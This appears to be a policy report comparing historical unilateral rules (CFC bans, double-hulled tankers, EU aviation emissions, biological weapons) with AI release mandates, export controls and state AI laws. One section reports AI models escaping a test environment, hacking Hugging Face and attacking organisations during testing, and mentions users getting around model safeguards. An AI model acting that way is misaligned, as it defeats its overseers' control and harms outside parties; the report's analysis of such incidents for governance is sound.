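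Double-hulled tankers rose from 4 percent of the world fleet in 1990 to 10 percent in 1994, and the National Research Council expected nearly the whole fleet to have double hulls by about 2020. Oil spills in American waters fell between 1991 and 1995, but the council didn't credit the double-hull rule, because the rule didn't force any tankers to retire until 1995. It thought tighter inspections and owners' fear of paying for spills were among the more likely causes.

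The council was also worried about the quality of the new ships. Some had single cargo tanks running the full width of the hull, which roughly doubled the expected spill compared with double-hulled ships whose tanks had a dividing wall. More than half of the double-hulled tankers under 160,000 tons had these undivided tanks, and they complied fully with the rules of the time. A few designs could also become unstable while loading. The United States had led in requiring double hulls but not in working out how to build them well.

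### Foreign flights in the EU carbon market, 2008 to 2016

The EU's Emissions Trading System makes companies hand over an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and reduces the total number of allowances over time. In 2008, the EU decided to include flights to and from Europe, whichever country the airline came from. The rule took effect on 1 January 2012, after a legal challenge by American airlines failed.

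Airlines bore the cost, although free allowances covered much of what they needed. Ryanair had expected to pay €15–20 million for 2012, but Sandbag (2013), a climate research group, reported that compliance was turning out cheaper than airlines had estimated. Even in 2026, with no free allowances left, the scheme adds only about €7 to an average trip within Europe, according to Brazzola (2026), in *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy*. Higher fuel prices that year added about €29.

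Foreign governments resisted much harder than those sums suggest. China barred its airlines from paying, as Australian Aviation's *EU to suspend aviation ETS scheme* (2012) reported. The United States and 23 other countries, including India and Russia, said the rule violated their sovereignty. They met in Moscow in February 2012 and agreed to coordinate retaliation, according to FlightGlobal, and Russia suggested it might stop European airlines from flying over Siberia. The US Congress passed a law to keep American airlines from complying.

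The threat to Airbus may have mattered most. Lewis and Volcovici (2012), in *no limits on carbon pollution*, reported that China was threatening to withhold aircraft orders and that leading European governments feared for their own airlines. In November 2012, the EU announced that it would "stop the clock" and charge only for flights within Europe while the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, looked for a global solution. Four days later, the head of Airbus wrote to China's aviation regulator that the company had been "very active" in supporting China's preference for a global scheme, according to Transport & Environment's *Is China dictating Europe's climate policy?*

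Many companies were more willing than their governments to comply with the European rule. Chinese and Indian airlines had refused to submit emissions data, but Sandbag's *Aviation and the EU ETS* (2013) found that most airlines obeyed the reduced scheme in 2012. Some, including Korean Air and FedEx, even kept their international flights in it when they no longer had to. They may have done so for profit, since an airline could make money by staying in if it had more free allowances than it needed. The rule won over many companies but failed to win over governments, which is a bad sign for a plan that relies on company compliance leading to government agreement.

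Vihma and van Asselt (2014), in *The Conflict over Aviation Emissions*, thought the opposition had more to do with power politics than with the details of the scheme. If they are right, a better-designed rule would have met much the same resistance. But the design probably still added to it, because the EU charged for emissions over the whole flight, including the part outside European airspace, and European governments kept the money. A double-hull rule, by contrast, raises no revenue for the country that imposes it.

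ICAO's members agreed on a global scheme called CORSIA in 2016, eight years after the European law. Under CORSIA, airlines buy credits from climate projects elsewhere to offset the part of the sector's emissions above a baseline, now 85 percent of the 2019 level. They don't need to cut their own emissions. Participation is voluntary for countries until 2027.

CORSIA is much weaker than the European scheme. Suppose an airline emits 100 tonnes and the whole sector is back at its 2019 level. Under CORSIA, the airline offsets 15 tonnes at the $10–22 a tonne that Brazzola reports, which costs $150–330. Under the European scheme, it needs allowances for all 100 tonnes at €66–93 each, which costs €6,600–9,300, at least twenty times as much.

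CORSIA covers about 60 percent of emissions from international flights because it leaves out routes involving China, India, Russia and Brazil. The EU had kept the option of returning to its original rule if the global scheme fell short. Euronews (2026) reported that if coverage was below 70 percent, the EU would probably include all flights leaving Europe, starting in January 2027.

The European Commission's more cautious proposal of July 2026 would add only flights to airports within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt, starting in 2029, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Proposes To Extend EU ETS To International Flights Beyond Europe*. That includes Dubai and Istanbul but not New York or Beijing. In *What the 2026 ETS review means for transport*, Transport & Environment welcomes the lower risk of retaliation and estimates that coverage would rise from 44 to 59 percent of emissions from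 departing flights. ICAO still objected, calling the proposal a unilateral expansion that would undermine CORSIA.

### Biological weapons, 1969 to 1972

In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research on them to defence. In February 1970 he extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. These decisions were about the government's own weapons, so they required nothing of companies.

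Giving up biological weapons was a small loss for the American armed forces. Nixon's advisers thought that the weapons were unreliable in battle and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. They also saw a danger in developing a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. The United States therefore had an interest in persuading other countries to give up biological weapons too.

Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons before Nixon spoke, and his announcement gave the idea new force. The Soviet Union at first insisted that the same treaty cover chemical weapons, but it dropped that condition in 1971. The two superpowers then submitted identical drafts, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, less than two and a half years after Nixon's announcement.

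Each party promises in Article I never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Article II gives each party nine months to destroy its stocks or convert them to peaceful use. The convention has no inspection system. Article VI lets a state that suspects cheating complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

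The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From about 1973, an organisation called Biopreparat developed the weapons under the cover of civilian medicine and agriculture, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 described the programme to Britain, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

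The convention has still been of some use. Nearly every state has now joined it, and no government openly claims a right to these weapons. But the American decision led quickly to a treaty mainly because the treaty required so little proof of compliance. That also made it easy for the Soviet Union to join while continuing its programme.

### What made the rules spread?

| | CFC sprays | Double hulls | Foreign flights | Biological weapons |
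|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of compliance** | Lost sales for US producers | About 10 cents a barrel | A few euros per trip | Small |
| **Substitute** | Ready for sprays, later for most other uses | A better ship | No cheap low-carbon fuel | Nuclear deterrence |
| **Chokepoint** | A few large producers | US ports | European airports | None |
| **Verification** | Fairly easy | Easy | Easy if airlines report | Very hard |
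| **Retaliation** | Little | Little | Severe threats | Little |
| **From first rule to agreement** | 9.5 years | 19 months | 8 years | 2.5 years |

The rules on double hulls and foreign flights are the most useful pair to compare because they were so alike. Both applied to foreign companies at ports or airports they had to use, both cost little per barrel or passenger, and inspectors could check compliance with both. By 1994, port authorities in Europe, the Americas and Australia were carrying out more than 40,000 ship inspections a year, according to the National Academies.

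Yet the United States got most of what it wanted in 19 months, while the EU retreated before collecting anything for long-haul flights. The difference was the EU's lack of protection against retaliation, not economic size, since the two economies were about equally large in 2012. China could hurt a major European company by buying aircraft from its competitors, and the United States also opposed the EU. When the United States made its own rule for tankers, no comparable power opposed it.

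A substitute helped most when the regulated companies could sell it themselves. DuPont expected higher profits from the chemicals that would replace CFCs, so a worldwide ban on CFCs became attractive to it. Airlines could not expect a similar gain, because low-carbon jet fuel costs more than kerosene and other companies sell most of it.

In two cases, the threat of a tougher national rule also did more to win companies over to an international one than the rule already in force. DuPont preferred the Montreal Protocol to the stricter limits it expected from the EPA. Brazzola writes that the airline industry had until recently regarded CORSIA as inadequate, but that its main associations began calling for a stronger CORSIA in 2026, when the EU was about to decide whether to charge for long-haul flights again.

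Verification had more effect on whether an agreement worked than on whether governments signed it. States agreed on biological weapons faster than on CFCs, although cheating on the weapons agreement was far easier to hide. A release mandate treaty could likewise attract many members quickly but change little if it required little evidence of compliance.

### How AI release mandates compare

A publication mandate most resembles the double-hull rule, because it adds a modest cost to a product that the company can go on selling. Anyone could also easily verify a developer's compliance by checking that the files were online.

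An analog model could pass such a check by having the right size and licence but still be a poor copy of the large model, just as some tankers had double hulls but badly arranged tanks. Outsiders would struggle to notice without access to the original. The mandate would need to come with technical standards for a good analog, or many developers might comply in ways that do little to help researchers.

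The CFC case suggests how AI developers might react. American producers lost sales after 1978 while their European rivals carried on as before. An American publication mandate could likewise expose American developers' methods while foreign rivals kept theirs secret. That would give American companies a reason to ask for the same rule abroad, as DuPont eventually did. But DuPont also expected to profit from the change, and it is hard to see how requiring every company to publish a small model would increase a developer's sales.

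If the EU adopted the mandate first, it would mostly affect American companies, as the aviation rule affected foreign airlines. The cost would be low, but the aviation rule's low cost didn't prevent retaliation. The United States would face less risk of retaliation if it regulated its own developers, since foreign governments have little reason to retaliate on behalf of American companies. The biological weapons case is least like a publication mandate, because publication is very hard to fake.

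A release gate has more in common with the CFC ban and the biological weapons convention. Like the CFC ban, it takes a product off the market, at least for a time. But DuPont could sell the replacement for its own CFCs, while a company with a gated model may lose waiting customers to a rival whose model has no gate.

The time available is also much shorter. The United States could wait nine years for a treaty on CFCs because the ozone layer was thinning slowly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A gate delays a release rather than stopping development, so its effect on the American lead should be milder. But if the lead is anywhere near that small, even the 19 months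 that the double-hull rule took would be too long to hold up American models while other countries have no gate.

A gate also resembles a port inspection, since officials check the product before it enters the market. But unlike a tanker, which has to dock somewhere, a model can reach users over the internet from a data centre in another country. The closest equivalent to a port for AI is probably the supply of advanced chips, which the United States already restricts. A European gate for American models would risk retaliation, as the aviation rule did, and the risk would probably be greater because a delayed release costs far more than a few euros per trip.

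A developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally, and a government could do so for military purposes, without triggering a release gate. A treaty made of release gates would therefore need some way to inspect unreleased models. Otherwise, a state could join the treaty and run a secret programme, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

AI developers also have more to lose than the makers of biological weapons did. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the risk from AI to that from nuclear and biological weapons, but notes that limits on AI could also sacrifice short-term economic gains, as environmental rules can. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did not face that objection because there was no profitable market for biological weapons.

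### Rules that nobody copied

These four cases can't show how often a national rule becomes an international one, because they are well known largely for the agreement or major dispute that followed. A national rule that other governments ignored usually leaves no treaty and gets little attention from historians, so a list of famous cases makes copying look more common than it is.

The main studies don't correct for this. Maxwell and Briscoe examine one industry, the National Research Council examines one law, and Vihma and van Asselt examine one dispute, so none of them offers a success rate. To calculate one, researchers would need a complete list, such as every product ban that rich countries adopted over twenty years, and then count how many spread. The rate may be low for rules that companies comply with first and governments then copy, since Siegmann and Anderljung noted a single documented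 EU example.

The four histories include some failures. The CFC spray ban would have looked like a failure in 1984, six years after it began, when the main European producers were still selling CFCs for sprays. The United States never persuaded the IMO to accept double hulls as the only permitted design. No one copied the full European charge on foreign flights.

Disasters may also explain some of this success. The *Exxon Valdez* spill came just before the double-hull law, the ozone hole just before the Montreal Protocol, and the *Erika* spill just before the faster retirement dates. Each frightened people in many countries at once, so governments might have agreed on new rules even if no country had gone first. The aviation rule followed no such disaster and was the least successful. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of the first country's law from that of the disaster.

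## What has happened when governments acted alone on AI?

The European Union, the United States and several American states have adopted AI rules without waiting for a treaty. Two allies followed the American restrictions on chips with their own within a year. Other countries have copied rules on AI models far less, though American states have copied one another's and Congress is considering a federal version.

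### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The EU AI Act of 2024 introduced the idea of regulating general-purpose models as a separate class. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then run tests that try to make the model misbehave, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

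The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The illustrative developer with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, well below the $3 billion or more in yearly profit it would lose by leaving the EU.

A voluntary Code of Practice spells out how developers can comply. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that the Code binds only the companies that sign it. They also describe a disagreement about whether signatories will follow it worldwide. Some researchers think a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more documents. Others reply that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so separate versions would cost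 too much. Both may be right, since a developer can add documents for one market after training a model, but changing the training for one market means making a separate model.

The first big test of enforcement began with accidents at two AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. The European Commission asked both companies for information in October and received their replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as December but might wait until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

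The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts some research done before a model goes on sale. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as replying that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If courts accept this, a law about models on the market can apply to an unreleased model, but only after something has gone wrong.

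The main drawback for the EU of acting first on AI has so far been friction with Washington. President Trump has accused it of using technology laws to target American companies, and formal investigations could make the dispute worse. The EU backed down over foreign flights when larger trading partners threatened its companies, and it has not yet shown that it would hold firm on AI.

### American chip controls and the allies who followed

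In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The rule also covered some chips that foreign companies made with American technology.

The US controls were weakest on chipmaking machines, because Dutch and Japanese companies made some of the most important ones and could have taken over the sales that American companies gave up. After months of talks, the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding in January 2023, but they never published its terms. Japan put 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment under export control that July. In September, the Netherlands began requiring export licences for some of the advanced machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing chips with light. Neither government named China in its rule.

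The two allies followed in about eleven months, faster than governments reached any of the agreements on CFCs, tankers, flights or biological weapons. Washington needed only two governments to act, and it had leverage over them because it could have extended its own rule to foreign machines that contained American parts. A release mandate provides no such leverage over a government whose developers don't depend on American supplies.

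The controls hurt the United States economically. China responded in 2023 by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 after Washington stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits.

The US government has since wavered. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres is a clear case of leakage, but the government did not issue a rule against it until November 2026. Allies that gave up sales at America's request may be slower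 to do so again.

It is hard to say whether the export controls worked. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls them a cautionary tale because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while they were in force. But the gap might have narrowed faster without them. The Economist expected a shortage of chips to slow Chinese attempts to match Anthropic's Mythos.

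### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered even foreigners on Anthropic's own staff in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and use the models' full hacking abilities.

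Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. A rule based on citizenship can therefore become a worldwide ban. On 26 June, the department let selected American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls four days later, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The reaction abroad was mostly to look for alternatives. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the Chinese developer Z.ai released its open GLM-5.2 model the next day, and that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model free of export-control risk. They treat both as responses to the order. Training such a model takes much longer than a day, so the order could at most have affected the timing and the advertising. Still, The Economist took the concern seriously enough to advise other countries to make sure their businesses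 could switch to non-American models running in non-American data centres.

In the United States, a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The legal question is serious because the department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. The order also relied partly on the Export Control Reform Act, which Upadhyay and colleagues would use for the opposite purpose, to make developers publish.

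The order also affected OpenAI, which limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the US government now decides in practice whether models can be released, without clear authority from Congress. The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models in August but did not publish it, so other governments would struggle to copy the system even if they wanted to.

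### From California to Congress

Copying has gone furthest among American states. California's governor vetoed the ambitious SB 1047 in 2024, and legislators then tried something lighter.

| Law | Signed | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Developers publish their safety frameworks |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and an oversight office |
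| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | An independent audit of safety practices |

States that copy each other's AI laws can gradually make the rules stricter, as happened with audits. CSIS reports that California legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 and then removed it, and that New York's bill also lost its requirement before the governor signed it. Illinois then passed an audit requirement less than a year after California's law. But none of the later state bills that CSIS compared included the "kill switch" from SB 1047, a duty to be able to shut a model down completely.

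The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the three laws appear coordinated and share definitions and core duties. It predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are.

The main resistance to state AI laws came from the federal government. The Trump administration backed a ban on them, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. In December, the president threatened to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. Colorado, Utah and Texas narrowed or withdrew legislation, but California, New York and Illinois went ahead. For states that acted first, the main downside was therefore the risk of losing federal funds.

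Some developers now want Congress to copy the states. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this "reverse federalism", meaning that Congress would adopt the core of the three laws and then stop states from regulating the same risks. This fits Belfield's prediction that companies would lobby for a single standard. But OpenAI wants the limit on state rules in return, and a treaty can't easily provide an equivalent, because no international body can overrule France the way Congress can overrule Illinois. A treaty could offer developers the same certainty only if its members promised not to add stricter rules of their own.

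The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Frontier developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The commerce secretary could also suspend AI development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

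Two other proposals would let the government intervene in an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes Anthropic's own draft bill, which would let a judge block a model that posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went further and would create a true release gate. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers would have to submit their most powerful models for federal testing before releasing them.

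None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Trahan has since proposed letting states keep stricter laws, but Obernolte has not accepted that change. President Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and he could veto any bill Congress passes.

### Have other countries copied rules on general-purpose models?

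Schwab and colleagues provide the best evidence on this. They examined the laws, guidance and bills of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, as they stood on 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting that applied to general-purpose AI.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of these areas, but only 85 of the 382 provisions are in binding law, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. Most of the non-binding provisions are in guidance, strategies or bills that legislatures have not passed.

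The twenty include the EU, and France and Germany, which EU law already binds, so seventeen could have copied the EU's duties on developers of general-purpose models. Only South Korea has adopted similar binding duties, and its law, like the EU's, uses a computing threshold. Kenya, Brazil, Chile and Nigeria have bills that would do something similar. Even if all four passed, only five of the seventeen would have such duties.

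Chile's AI bill has stalled. Experts told Schwab and colleagues that the government's revised text closely followed the EU AI Act, and that universities, companies and civil society groups all opposed it. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not pushed the bill forward.

It is also unclear how much of the EU's approach Korea adopted. According to the mapping's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but according to its detailed findings, Article 30 of Korea's law does. Neither Korea nor any other non-EU jurisdiction in the group legally requires developers to report serious incidents.

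Switzerland has almost no rules of its own on general-purpose AI. An expert reviewer attributed this to its reliance on the EU AI Act's reach beyond the EU, which supports the worry that compliance with a foreign law makes a country less likely to copy it.

These governments have no frontier developer at home and have mostly placed duties on banks, online platforms and government suppliers, which their regulators already supervise. Such duties can have more effect than their legal form suggests. A Japanese expert said that companies there take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". But guidance to a company that buys a model doesn't make the developer test the model.

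The count may rise, since the EU's duties were less than a year old when the mapping ended, and the American ban on CFC sprays took far longer than that to have much effect abroad. The sample is also not random, so one in seventeen is not a worldwide success rate. But Schwab and colleagues based their categories partly on the EU Act, which should have made close copies easy to find.

### Does acting first hand the lead to China?

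Senator John Fetterman rejected a proposed moratorium on data centres, writing, "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China," PBS reported. Many American politicians share this objection to unilateral measures. Its strength depends on how large the lead is and how much a particular rule would shrink it.

America's lead over China in AI is probably less than a year. In May 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported a Commerce Department finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind the best American ones. The Economist wrote in July that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, matched the best American models of the previous generation. These comparisons cover models that outsiders can test, so they may miss stronger systems that developers keep private.

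A moratorium on data centres would keep shrinking that lead for as long as it lasted, because developers would run short of computing power. A release gate would shrink it less. If a gate delayed every American release by three months while research continued as before, the lead in released models would fall from eight months to five and stay there, because the delay would not grow from one model to the next. The June order kept Fable offline for about eighteen days, or roughly 7 percent of an eight-month lead. A gate could reduce the lead further if lost sales left developers with less money for research, or if reviews became longer with each model.

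A publication mandate need not delay a model's release, because a developer can publish its safety framework the same day. An analog can follow one to three months later. The risk is that rivals learn from what the developer publishes.

The dispute over distillation makes that risk politically important. In September 2026, US security agencies accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on a large scale. An analog-model mandate would require American developers to distil their own models and publish the results under licences that let Chinese companies use them. The US government would find such a law hard to defend so soon after making those accusations.

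The loss might be modest. An analog has at most 5 percent of the large model's parameters, so a rival that copied it would get a small model's abilities. Chinese developers already publish much larger models. The training scripts and data description could be more useful to them, since these might reveal methods a company could apply at full scale. A legislature could reduce the risk by requiring developers to give that material only to approved researchers, but this would make it harder for outsiders to check the analog's quality.

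Open Chinese models also limit what a gate can achieve. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. These figures don't cover the whole market, and OpenRouter's users probably care more about price than most buyers do, since the service lets them switch easily between models. But Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on Alibaba's open Qwen models.

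Graylin and Rosenwasser also challenge the assumption that China won't regulate AI. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the country's internet regulator before launch. Companies had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025. Chinese developers have still been catching up despite these requirements.

This weakens the claim that regulation always makes a country lose its position. It is weaker evidence that China would match an American safety rule. The Chinese reviews focus heavily on political content, and they apply to services for the public in China, so a developer can publish the same model's weights for users abroad. A rule to block the release of models with dangerous capabilities would need different tests and would have to cover open-weight releases.

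Graylin and Rosenwasser see Beijing's advice to its developers not to buy Nvidia's H200 chips as another sign of restraint. They argue that a country that put the AI race above everything else would buy the better chip. But they also say that Beijing wanted to create demand for Chinese chips. Beijing could be accepting slower progress now so that it can become independent of American suppliers and win later.

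### How could a law limit the risk of acting first?

A legislature can reduce the risk by making some duties depend on time or on what other countries do. AI bills already contain several such clauses, though mostly for domestic reasons.

A reciprocity clause treats other countries differently depending on their own rules. The closest example is in the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. The act would ban exports of AI computing infrastructure to "countries that do not have safeguards in place" for safety, workers and the environment (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

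This would give other governments a strong reason to pass laws, but it would not protect the United States if they refused, since the American moratorium would continue. It could also harm allies first. If "safeguards" meant binding duties on AI developers, then among the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU and South Korea would have a good claim to qualify, and Britain and Japan would lose access to American chips.

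A delayed start gives other governments time to follow before developers bear the full cost. The EU waited a year between applying its duties to new models and enforcing them, and the analog-model proposal makes its first year voluntary. A delay also gives negotiators a date to work towards. But a legislature can keep postponing a duty, and Schwab and colleagues cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht's complaint that the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its Act.

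An expiry date lets a country drop its AI rules if no other country adopts similar ones. The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, included transparency and audit duties that "would expire automatically after three years unless renewed by Congress", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Its limits on state laws would have expired at the same time, which suggests that the sponsors were mainly concerned with the dispute between Washington and the states. An expiry date could also support an international plan if Congress had to review how many other countries had adopted similar rules before voting on renewal.

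By contrast, nothing another country did would end the proposed data centre moratorium, because lifting it would depend on Congress. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes the bill's text, under which the moratorium "shall not be lifted until legislation is passed" that expressly ends it.

The strongest protection is a duty that begins only when other states act. Neither Saxena's account of the FRONTIER Act nor Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) mentions such a duty. Sen. Bernie Sanders's planned ban on superintelligence would make it US policy "to pursue international agreements", but his office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* does not say that the ban depends on them. Some developers might welcome such a condition. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in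 January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies would pause too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said something similar in February.

American states have already used this kind of clause outside AI. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each member promises to give its presidential electors to the winner of the national vote, but only once states with 270 of the 538 electoral votes have joined. Maryland could therefore join first, in 2007, without putting itself at a disadvantage. The compact has not yet taken effect, so joining has not changed how Maryland awards its electors.

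A legislature can avoid that outcome by combining a firm duty with a conditional one. For its 2020 climate target, the EU promised to cut emissions by 20 percent whatever happened, and by 30 percent if other developed countries made comparable commitments. They didn't, so the target stayed at 20 percent. An AI law could require developers to publish safety frameworks immediately and add a release gate once other host countries had passed one.

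If an American gate began only when a Chinese gate was in force, and the Chinese gate began only when the American one was, neither would ever begin. Each law would therefore need to start once the other country had passed a matching law, even if that law was not yet in force. Each would also need to specify who decides whether the laws match, because a government that wanted to avoid the duty could always find a difference.

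## How many countries does cooperation need in theory?

Economists have studied this question mainly for environmental treaties. They treat what a treaty provides, such as a stable climate, as a public good, which means that nobody can exclude others from it and one country's use leaves no less for the rest. Published knowledge of how to make AI models safer is also a public good. Each country would like others to provide such goods so that it can benefit without contributing, which economists call free-riding. No world government can force states to contribute, so a treaty lasts only if its members prefer staying to leaving.

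### Does every country have to take part?

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it can also be the largest single contribution or the smallest. The economist Scott Barrett applied these categories to countries in a chapter of International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006):

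- **Summation goods** grow with each participant. A cut in greenhouse gas emissions helps equally wherever it happens.
- **Best-shot goods** need one provider. Researchers in the United States developed polio vaccines for Americans, and the whole world now uses them.
- **Weakest-link goods** fail if one capable party stays out. A disease that survives in one country can return to all the others.

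Publishing an analog model could be a best-shot good. If safety methods that researchers develop on one company's analog also work on other companies' models, the world needs only one good analog, and a single host country can require it. Armstrong and colleagues found that refusal directions transfer between model families, which is some evidence for this. But to study faults specific to one developer's data or training, researchers need that developer's own analog, so for these faults publication is a summation good. Each host country that joins adds analogs of its developers' models, and the benefit from these doesn't shrink if other countries stay out.

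Countries are tempted to wait for someone else to pay for best-shot goods. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted that free-riding would be greatest for best-shot goods and least for weakest-link goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. A country will still act alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost, as the American benefit from polio vaccines did. An analog that costs a few million dollars is probably worth the whole cost to a host country, unless publication also gives away valuable trade secrets.

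Preventing a dangerous release is closer to a weakest-link good. If five host countries have release gates and a sixth lets its developer publish a dangerous model's weights, people in all six can download them. A country with no capable developer can't undermine the agreement this way, so every host country needs a release gate, but other countries don't.

How close a gate comes to a pure weakest-link good depends on how likely an ungated developer is to release something dangerous. Suppose five frontier developers each have the same independent chance of releasing something dangerous in a given year unless a gate stops them. The table gives the chance of at least one dangerous release.

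| Developers without a gate | If each has a 10% chance | If each has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 27% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

If each of the five developers has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, each gate reduces the overall danger by about 7 to 10 percentage points, so even a partial agreement is worth having. If the chance is 90 percent each, gates on four developers reduce the danger very little until the fifth has one too.

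Weakest-link goods can be fairly easy to supply, because the last country to join has a strong reason to do so. Smallpox eradication cost about $100 million more than controlling the disease would have, and it saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Once every other country was free of smallpox, the last one could eliminate it and stop vaccinating too. But the last country without a release gate has a reason not to adopt one, because its developers can win customers while their rivals wait. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* lists "mutual restraint" separately from weakest links in its table of contents, and a release gate has features of both.

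### The smallest agreement that holds together

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked what a treaty can achieve when no third party can enforce it. A simple version of the model appears in Ruhr-Uni Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on Barrett's later work. It has three stages:

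1. Each state decides whether to join.
2. The members decide together whether to comply.
3. Each outsider decides for itself whether to do the same.

Each complying state pays a cost c and gives every state, including itself, a benefit b. The benefit is smaller than the cost, so no state would comply alone. If k members comply, each of them gets

k × b − c.

This is positive only if k is greater than c/b. The smallest coalition worth keeping is therefore the smallest whole number above c/b.

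Take 20 states, with b = 3 and c = 10. Then c/b is 3.33, and the smallest coalition has four members.

| Complying states | Each complying state gets | Each outsider gets | All 20 together get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 150 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 200 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 250 |
| 19 | 47 | 57 | 950 |
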